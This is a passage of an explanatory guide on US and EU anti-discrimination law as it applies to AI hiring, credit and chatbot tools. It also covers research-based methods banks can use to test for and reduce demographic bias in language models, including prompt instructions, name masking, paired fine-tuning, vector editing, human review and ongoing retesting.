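None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminated. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

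On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse a much larger class action over race, sex, age and disability. Sellers reported that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's software in the relevant period, but we can't tell from that figure how many its AI had scored. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It also argues that the disputed features differ from one another and that each employer chooses whether to turn them on.

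Workday points out that applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers in the plaintiffs' statements that had turned on a disputed feature and from the nearly 500 that had not. This helps Workday's case less than it seems to, because most applications to any employer end that way. Whether the tool raised one group's rejection rate more than another's is the important question, and it can't be determined from those statements.

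Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. A bank that doesn't record which groups its applicants belong to has the same problem showing that its tool is fair. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Even if Workday loses, banks that use such software will remain responsible, as employers, for discrimination in their own hiring. The vendor would be liable as well.

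### City and state rules

New York City's Local Law 144 deals with hiring tools directly. Employers must publish the results of a yearly independent audit and give candidates ten business days' notice before using the tool (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). The auditor compares selection rates using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no pass mark. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so a tool that marks down older applicants could get a report showing no problems.

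In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The auditors found that the city had misrouted complaints and carried out superficial reviews. Mills reports that since January 2026 the city has begun its own investigations and issued its first real fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

Some states have gone beyond audits. Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have been liable for AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and they may not use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, explicitly apply the state's employment law to automated hiring systems. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

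In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states also declared that disparate impact remains valid and enforceable under state and federal law. A bank that recruits nationally can't stop testing just because the federal government has pulled back.

### Credit

The main federal law against discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It forbids discrimination in any part of a credit transaction on grounds including race, sex, age and marital status, and covers loans to businesses as well as consumers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

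Regulation B recognised disparate impact until the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed it. The rule was published on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. The bureau adopted it as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. By KPMG's (2026) summary, the bureau reasoned that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic, and that these words do not refer to an action's effects.

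The change matters most for proxies. Under the new rule, the 12-point gap in the earlier postcode example no longer violates Regulation B by itself. The bank could still violate it by choosing postcodes as a stand-in for race, because that would be disparate treatment. It could also be disparate treatment if an assistant recommends different decisions on applications that differ only in the stated race, as GPT-4 Turbo did in the mortgage audit.

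Other laws may still cover the postcode gap. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015. States have their own lending laws. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* also notes that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

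The new rule also affects what a chatbot may tell people before they apply. Regulation B forbids lenders from discouraging applications on a prohibited basis. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), that ban now focuses on statements of an intent to discriminate rather than on the negative impression a customer might get. Women who get vaguer answers from a chatbot about business loans will therefore find it harder to complain of discouragement. A paired test could still be evidence of disparate treatment if the conversation counts as part of a credit transaction.

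### Why customer service is less clear

A customer who asks about a lost card isn't applying for a job or a loan, so most of these rules don't apply. The part of the Civil Rights Act that covers businesses open to the public lists hotels, restaurants and theatres, but not banks. An older federal law forbids racial discrimination in making and carrying out contracts, but the customer has to prove the discrimination was intentional. Disabled customers are in a stronger position because the Americans with Disabilities Act names banks.

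The CFPB tried to close this gap in 2022 by telling its examiners to treat discrimination in any consumer financial service as an unfair practice. A federal court in Texas struck the policy down the following year.

Dialect is not itself a protected characteristic, so when a chatbot misunderstands African American English, the customer would have to connect the failure to race. A court may accept that the software simply handled some grammar badly. The Rufus audit could therefore show a quality-of-service harm without showing a breach of federal law.

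European customers have clearer protection. EU law forbids discrimination by race and sex in access to services, including indirect discrimination, roughly the same as disparate impact. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also covers services and protects more characteristics.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems by what they are for, so the same language model can fall into different classes. Tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates are high-risk, as are tools that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, though not of companies. An ordinary service chatbot and an assistant that only explains savings products are not high-risk. If the bank starts using the chatbot to judge whether a customer could repay a loan, that use is high-risk.

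Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, usually the vendor. It has to manage risks, check its data for bias, keep logs, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act allows providers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity for bias checks where this is strictly necessary, which helps with missing records.

The bank has duties too. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them. Before using a tool to assess individuals' creditworthiness, it must assess the effects on their fundamental rights. A bank that uses a general-purpose assistant to rank CVs may become the provider without meaning to, and take on the vendor's duties as well as its own.

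These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

| System | Class | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that screens job applicants | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Tool that assesses an individual's creditworthiness | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
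| AI in products under EU safety rules, such as lifts or medical devices | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Ordinary service chatbot | Not high-risk, but customers must know it is AI | 2 August 2026 |

The 2028 date will rarely apply to banks. A high-risk tool already on the market before the date that applies to it is generally exempt from the new duties until its maker significantly changes the design, so some older hiring tools may remain exempt after that date.

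The Act sets no maximum gap between groups. A bank could complete all the required paperwork and still break discrimination laws. Those laws already apply, and the postponement doesn't affect them.

### Fixing one violation can cause another

The two American standards can conflict when a bank tries to repair a gap. Suppose the tool that advances 50% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants uses a cut-off of 80 points. The bank could lower the cut-off for Black applicants to 78 and bring both rates to 50%. But then a Black applicant with 79 points would get an interview and a White applicant with the same score would not. That is disparate treatment, and Title VII specifically forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

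Discarding the results can also be unlawful. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which White firefighters did better than others. It threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the department had no "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose such a lawsuit, so discarding the results was itself disparate treatment.

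The Office of Legal Counsel argues more broadly that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On that view, a bank could be discriminating if it dropped a penalty for career gaps in order to advance more Black applicants. The Court in *Ricci* was more permissive and allowed employers to consider, before using a test, how to make it fair to all groups. A bank is therefore safer if it changes a criterion for everyone before the next round of hiring and records evidence that the old criterion did not predict good work.

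This conflict mostly concerns gaps in overall outcomes. If a paired test finds that a tool's output changes with a person's name, removing that effect means treating equally qualified people alike, which neither standard forbids.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows lenders to run special programmes for economically disadvantaged groups. The consumer-law group NCLC argues that the new Regulation B practically stops for-profit lenders from running them. If so, banks would have fewer lawful ways to offset a gap in approvals.

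The same rules apply to tools that favour Black applicants. A bank can't defend such a preference as a business necessity to offset its recruiters' bias against Black applicants, because that defence doesn't apply to intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans, and the EEOC's withdrawal of its own guidance in 2026 did not reverse those decisions (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026). But a preference that a model picked up in post-training is not a plan the bank adopted.

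## Reducing the differences and checking again

A bank that finds a gap can try several remedies, from adding one sentence to the prompt to taking the model off the task. None is reliable enough for the bank to skip testing again, because a remedy can close one gap and leave or widen another. Giving one group extra points is rarely an option, since US law forbids separate cut-offs by race or sex on hiring tests.

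### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the model's standing instructions telling it to ignore race, sex and similar traits. This takes minutes and needs no access to the model's internals. In the mortgage audit, such a line closed GPT-4 Turbo's gap in approvals.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still works when the prompt looks like a real employer's. They used 111 real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each person. They tried four instructions, from a short reminder about the law to several paragraphs on fairness. One told the model neither to favour nor to harm disadvantaged groups.

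With a bare prompt, four open models had gaps of 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company name, job locations and a description of the company's culture copied from Meta's careers page. With the same instructions against bias, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps that appeared favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

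Other details of the prompt also affected the racial gap. It disappeared when the three commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, and came back when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

These models are now old, and the main results all come from prompts that contained an instruction, so they don't show how large the gaps would have been without one. Part of the increase may also come from lower acceptance rates. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the bare prompt and 40% with the realistic one, and a gap can't be large when a model accepts nearly everyone. The larger gap still matters to a bank because real hiring is selective.

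Reading the model's explanations won't reveal the failure. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, describing the candidate's government IT experience as "transferable", but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly citing the fact that the experience was mostly in government. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one of them.

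A paired test that uses the bank's own adverts, company description and selection rate does reveal the failure. The bank should also compare the overall share of applicants accepted before and after the instruction was added, in case it has made the tool stricter or more lenient for everyone.

### Removing names and group fields

A bank can also delete the cues before the text reaches the model. Software for this is good at finding names. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a free filter from OpenAI replaced every Japanese candidate's name with a placeholder.

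Removing only the obvious field, such as stated gender, reduces the differences less. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in 12 situations where the person chosen would benefit, such as a promotion or mortgage decision. Each person had a name, a field stating their gender, and a document such as a manager's evaluation. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time.

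The models chose the woman in 56.4% of nearly 24,000 decisions. When Rozado deleted the gender field but left the names, they still chose her in 54.1%, so about two thirds of the excess over 50% remained. In a similar experiment on ethnicity, the models chose White candidates very slightly less often. Deleting the ethnicity field removed this difference even though the names remained, but the names may have been weak signals of ethnicity. Rozado recommends masking names too, but the experiments didn't test this.

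Even without names, other details in a résumé can reveal a person's group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 versions of 100 résumés for Singapore, with no names but with different languages, hobbies and activities. Models could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, and the hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Asking the models for explanations may have made the bias worse. Brief reasoning had removed the bias in the American experiment with Meta's text, so a bank can't assume that explanations help.

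Anonymising a CV can fail to hide the applicant's gender, even when a chatbot wrote it. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) describes German CVs that ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen models wrote for people with identical qualifications but different names. The researchers anonymised the text and made its wording gender-neutral, but gender was still recoverable.

A recoverable cue sometimes affects the decision. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their test résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may differ in prestige as well as in what they signal about race.

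Once the software removes names, a test that changes only names will find no difference, so the bank needs pairs of applications that differ in the remaining cues, such as membership of a Black students' society. To compare results for real applicants by group, the bank has to keep group data in a separate file that the model and the recruiters can't see.

In a chatbot, masking can remove a customer's name but not her dialect.

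### Training on matched pairs

A bank that tunes its own model can train it to treat two versions of a text alike. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, using 2,019 tweets in African American English and their standard English translations. Earlier researchers had used the same texts to study covert bias.

They first had three models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models gave the standard versions better ratings, and the differences were larger when both versions were in the same prompt. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size (the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) was 52% higher when it rated both versions together than when it rated one tweet at a time.

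The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 80% of the pairs. For both tweets in a pair, the correct answer was the score the model had originally given the standard one. If the model had rated the standard tweet 4 for intelligence and the dialect tweet 3, the training pushed both towards 4.

When the trained model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. When it rated them side by side, the changes were generally smaller and went in both directions. One likely reason is that the target scores came from tweets rated alone, so the model got little training in comparing two writers. Instructing the model to rate fairly sometimes worked better than training it, but the effect varied more with the wording and from run to run.

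This result comes from one small model and one set of tweets, and the ratings are not decisions about customers. It is still a warning for a bank that trains its model on single applications and then uses it to rank them. The training examples should have the same format as the real task.

The bank could pair a complaint in dialect with the same complaint in standard English and train the chatbot to give the same good reply to both. It has to check that reply first, because the chatbot will also learn any mistakes the model or a member of staff made in answering the standard version. The bank also needs to test the chatbot on complaints that were not in the training set and on groups the training didn't cover. In the Olmo models, training on example answers doubled the penalty for older applicants.

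Opposite errors can cancel out in an average, so Kondapally and colleagues also measured the size of the differences regardless of direction, and a bank should do the same.

### Editing the model's internal representation

Researchers can also change how a model represents a group while it is running. The idea is older than today's language models. In a table of word vectors, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" gives a gender direction. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the bias of a word by how far its vector pointed along that direction:

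bias(w) = w · (he − she)

They then removed this component from words that should be neutral. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", and the measured bias was gone.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender bias remained after the removal. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 that had leaned most towards women, and used a program to sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the words' original lean with 99.9% accuracy before the removal and 92.5% after it, compared with about 50% for random sorting.

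The method had moved "nurse" away from "she" but left it close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In another test, a classifier was trained on 1,000 words and then predicted whether 4,000 others had originally leaned male or female. Its accuracy fell only from 98.3% before the method was applied to 88.9% afterward. So a program that screened résumés using these vectors could still learn to prefer words associated with men, even though the official measure of bias was zero.

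Karvonen and Marks used a related method on language models, but judged it by hiring decisions instead of by the direction they had removed. They first ran short invented texts about Black and White people through each model and averaged its internal vectors for each group. The difference between the two averages gave a direction, u, scaled to a length of 1. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Whenever the model then read a résumé, they adjusted each vector v:

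v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Suppose the texts about White people average 1 along the direction and those about Black people average 3, so the midpoint b is 2. A vector at 2.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 1.3 moves up by 0.7, so both end at 2. The researchers did this for every word in every layer, and did the same for gender. Moving the vectors to zero instead of to the midpoint damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

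The editing reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when a college was the only cue, even though the direction came from different texts. This is better evidence than the early work on word vectors had, because the tests did not rely on the method's own definition of bias.

However, it had side effects. The table shows each model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates it accepted with the realistic prompt.

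| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of the bias. That is hard to believe for Gemma 3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. The largest gap between groups that they report for any combination of model and prompt is 15 points, and closing it by raising the less favoured group to the level of the other would add only 7.5 points to the overall rate. The editing probably changed something else about how the model judged candidates. A bank would have to check that the edited model still prefers the better applicants, because neither MMLU nor an acceptance rate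 measures this.

Most banks can't use this remedy because it needs access to the model's internal vectors. A bank that runs an open model has that access, as does a vendor that trains its own. The experiments compared only Black and White people and men and women, and did not test for bias by age or disability. Karvonen and Marks also cite an earlier attempt on smaller models that removed about half of the racial bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed. If the editing has only hidden a bias, the pairs most likely to reveal it are those with cues that weren't used to find the direction, such as hobbies or dialect.

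### Adding a human reviewer

Banks often rely on staff to catch a model's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this at the University of Washington in *No Thoughts Just AI*, with 528 people and 1,526 hiring decisions. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose more people from one group than from the other.

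The researchers controlled the AI's recommendations. They based the moderate bias on how three real models rank résumés using vectors, and they made the severe bias total. These results are for well-paid jobs.

| AI recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | People favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
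| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, people followed it almost exactly. When it was total, they resisted slightly. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that people may notice the bias, but not strongly enough to cancel it. The recommendations swayed even participants who called them poor. When the AI recommended no White candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than people who received no recommendations.

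Some participants took an Implicit Association Test before choosing. They favoured Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13 points more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for bias training.

The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, so professionals might do better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each chose between 12 pairs of loan or job applicants, and their pay depended on how well one of the chosen applicants had repaid money or done sums. Some got advice from a program that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and some from one that ignored both traits. (Both programs were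 simple statistical models, not language models.)

The professionals followed the advice much less than the online volunteers did. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They favoured women without advice, men with the discriminatory program, and neither with the fair one. The fair program didn't remove their bias about nationality, partly because they overrode its advice to suit their own preferences.

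A reviewer may pass on the model's bias or add their own. The bank can find out which by recording every override. Suppose recruiters reinstate 8% of the rejected applicants from group A and 3% of those from group B. If the rejected applicants in both groups were equally good, the review has widened the gap between the groups.

People in the American experiment chose fairly when they saw no recommendation, which suggests having reviewers judge at least a sample of files before they see the score. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends setting clear rules on when to override the AI and giving reviewers data on their own decisions and possible biases. These experiments have not shown that such measures work, so a bank that adopts them should test the reviewers and the tool together.

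### Not using the model for the task

If a gap survives the other remedies, the bank can take some or all of the task away from the model. For a disputed charge, the chatbot could show a button that opens a fixed form, so that the outcome no longer depends on how the customer words the problem. In recruiting, a model could extract each applicant's licences and years of experience and leave the scoring to a written rule. Checking those facts against the résumé is much easier than checking a score for "fit".

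A bank should test whatever replaces the model in the same way it tested the model. A rule that counts years of unbroken employment may exclude more women than the model did, and human recruiters have biases too. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several language models with a model built for hiring on both accuracy and bias. A bank should compare its own options on both measures, so that it knows whether the fairer option is worse at finding good applicants, and by how much.

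### When one gap closes and another opens

Suppose a bank's screening tool advances fewer Black applicants than White ones, and the bank adds two sentences to the prompt: "Ignore race and sex. Look for fast career progress." Before and after the change, the bank tests the tool on 2,000 pairs of applicants who differ in race and 2,000 pairs in which one applicant is under 35 and the other is over 45. The figures are invented.

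| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Only the White applicant advanced | 90 pairs | 46 pairs |
| Only the Black applicant advanced | 40 pairs | 40 pairs |
| **Gap by race** | **2.5 points** | **0.3 points** |
| Only the younger applicant advanced | 70 pairs | 130 pairs |
| Only the older applicant advanced | 50 pairs | 50 pairs |
| **Gap by age** | **1.0 point** | **4.0 points** |

The gap by race has nearly disappeared, with McNemar's statistic falling from 18.5 to 0.3. The gap by age has grown, with the statistic rising from 3.0, which chance could explain, to 34.7. A bank that tested only race would have missed the larger age gap and concluded that its changes had worked.

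The bank should also check that the changes aren't noise. The gap by race fell by 2.2 points and the gap by age rose by 3.0 points. If the two rounds of tests are treated as independent, the standard errors of these changes are 0.7 and 0.9 points. Each change is about three times its standard error, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

The bank should next test each sentence alone. Suppose the first gives gaps of 0.4 points by race and 1.1 by age. Then the second sentence probably caused the problem, perhaps by making older applicants' careers look slow. The bank can drop it and keep the first. It should then confirm the result on new pairs, because it chose this prompt using the old ones, where the prompt may have done well by chance. It also needs more pairs for age, because a gap of about one point may have been there from the start.

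### Checking after launch

The bank should repeat the test whenever someone changes the model, the standing instructions, the guardrails or the documents the model reads, because the earlier result is no longer reliable. Documents are included because, in the experiment with Meta's careers page, a description of the company's culture was enough to create a gap.

A new model can behave quite differently from an earlier one by the same developer. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) changed names and activities on real résumés to signal race. GPT-4o scored the Asian versions 0.29 points higher than the originals, while GPT-4o-mini scored them 0.02 points lower. But when the models ranked applicants, GPT-4o-mini separated the racial groups more than GPT-4o did. A bank that switched to GPT-4o-mini because of the scores could have increased the racial differences in its rankings.

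Vendors may update a model without telling their clients. To detect this, the bank can send the model the same 300 inputs every week. If about 5% of the decisions normally differ from one week to the next and the figure jumps to 20%, something has changed and the full test is due.

Retests can also raise false alarms. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons in which open models had to choose between two résumés. One group's selection rate was 0.39 of the other's, far below the four-fifths threshold, but the test format and the order of the résumés caused the difference. In Rozado's experiments, too, the models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time, a stronger preference than the one for women. Rozado recommends averaging several runs with the candidates in random order, in live decisions as well as in tests. Even a fair system will occasionally fail a monthly test by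 chance, so the bank should repeat the test on new pairs before acting on a surprising result.

The bank should also keep comparing the outcomes of real people by group, where the law lets it hold the data. Small gaps can take several quarters to detect. If 1,000 people from each of two groups apply every quarter and the tool advances about 30% of them, the measured gap has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a true gap of three points could easily go unnoticed. After a year, the standard error falls to about one point, and the same gap would probably be detected. The bank should record the dates of any changes to the system, or it may average the results of a fair version with those of an unfair one.

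Banks seldom know which chatbot users speak a dialect, so someone has to read conversations. The readers should include people who speak the customers' dialects. A random sample shows how often the chatbot solves the customer's problem. A second sample of chats in which the customer rephrased a question or gave up will contain more failures to learn from, but the bank shouldn't use it to estimate how common failures are.

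Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. For each one, the bank should save the exact messages, the reply and the version of the system. It can then run the original case and a copy with only the cue changed, repeating each many times because the answers vary. If the system fails on a customer's dialect message in 14 of 20 runs and on the same message in standard language in 3 of 20, the dialect probably contributed to the failure, and the bank can add the pair to its regular test.
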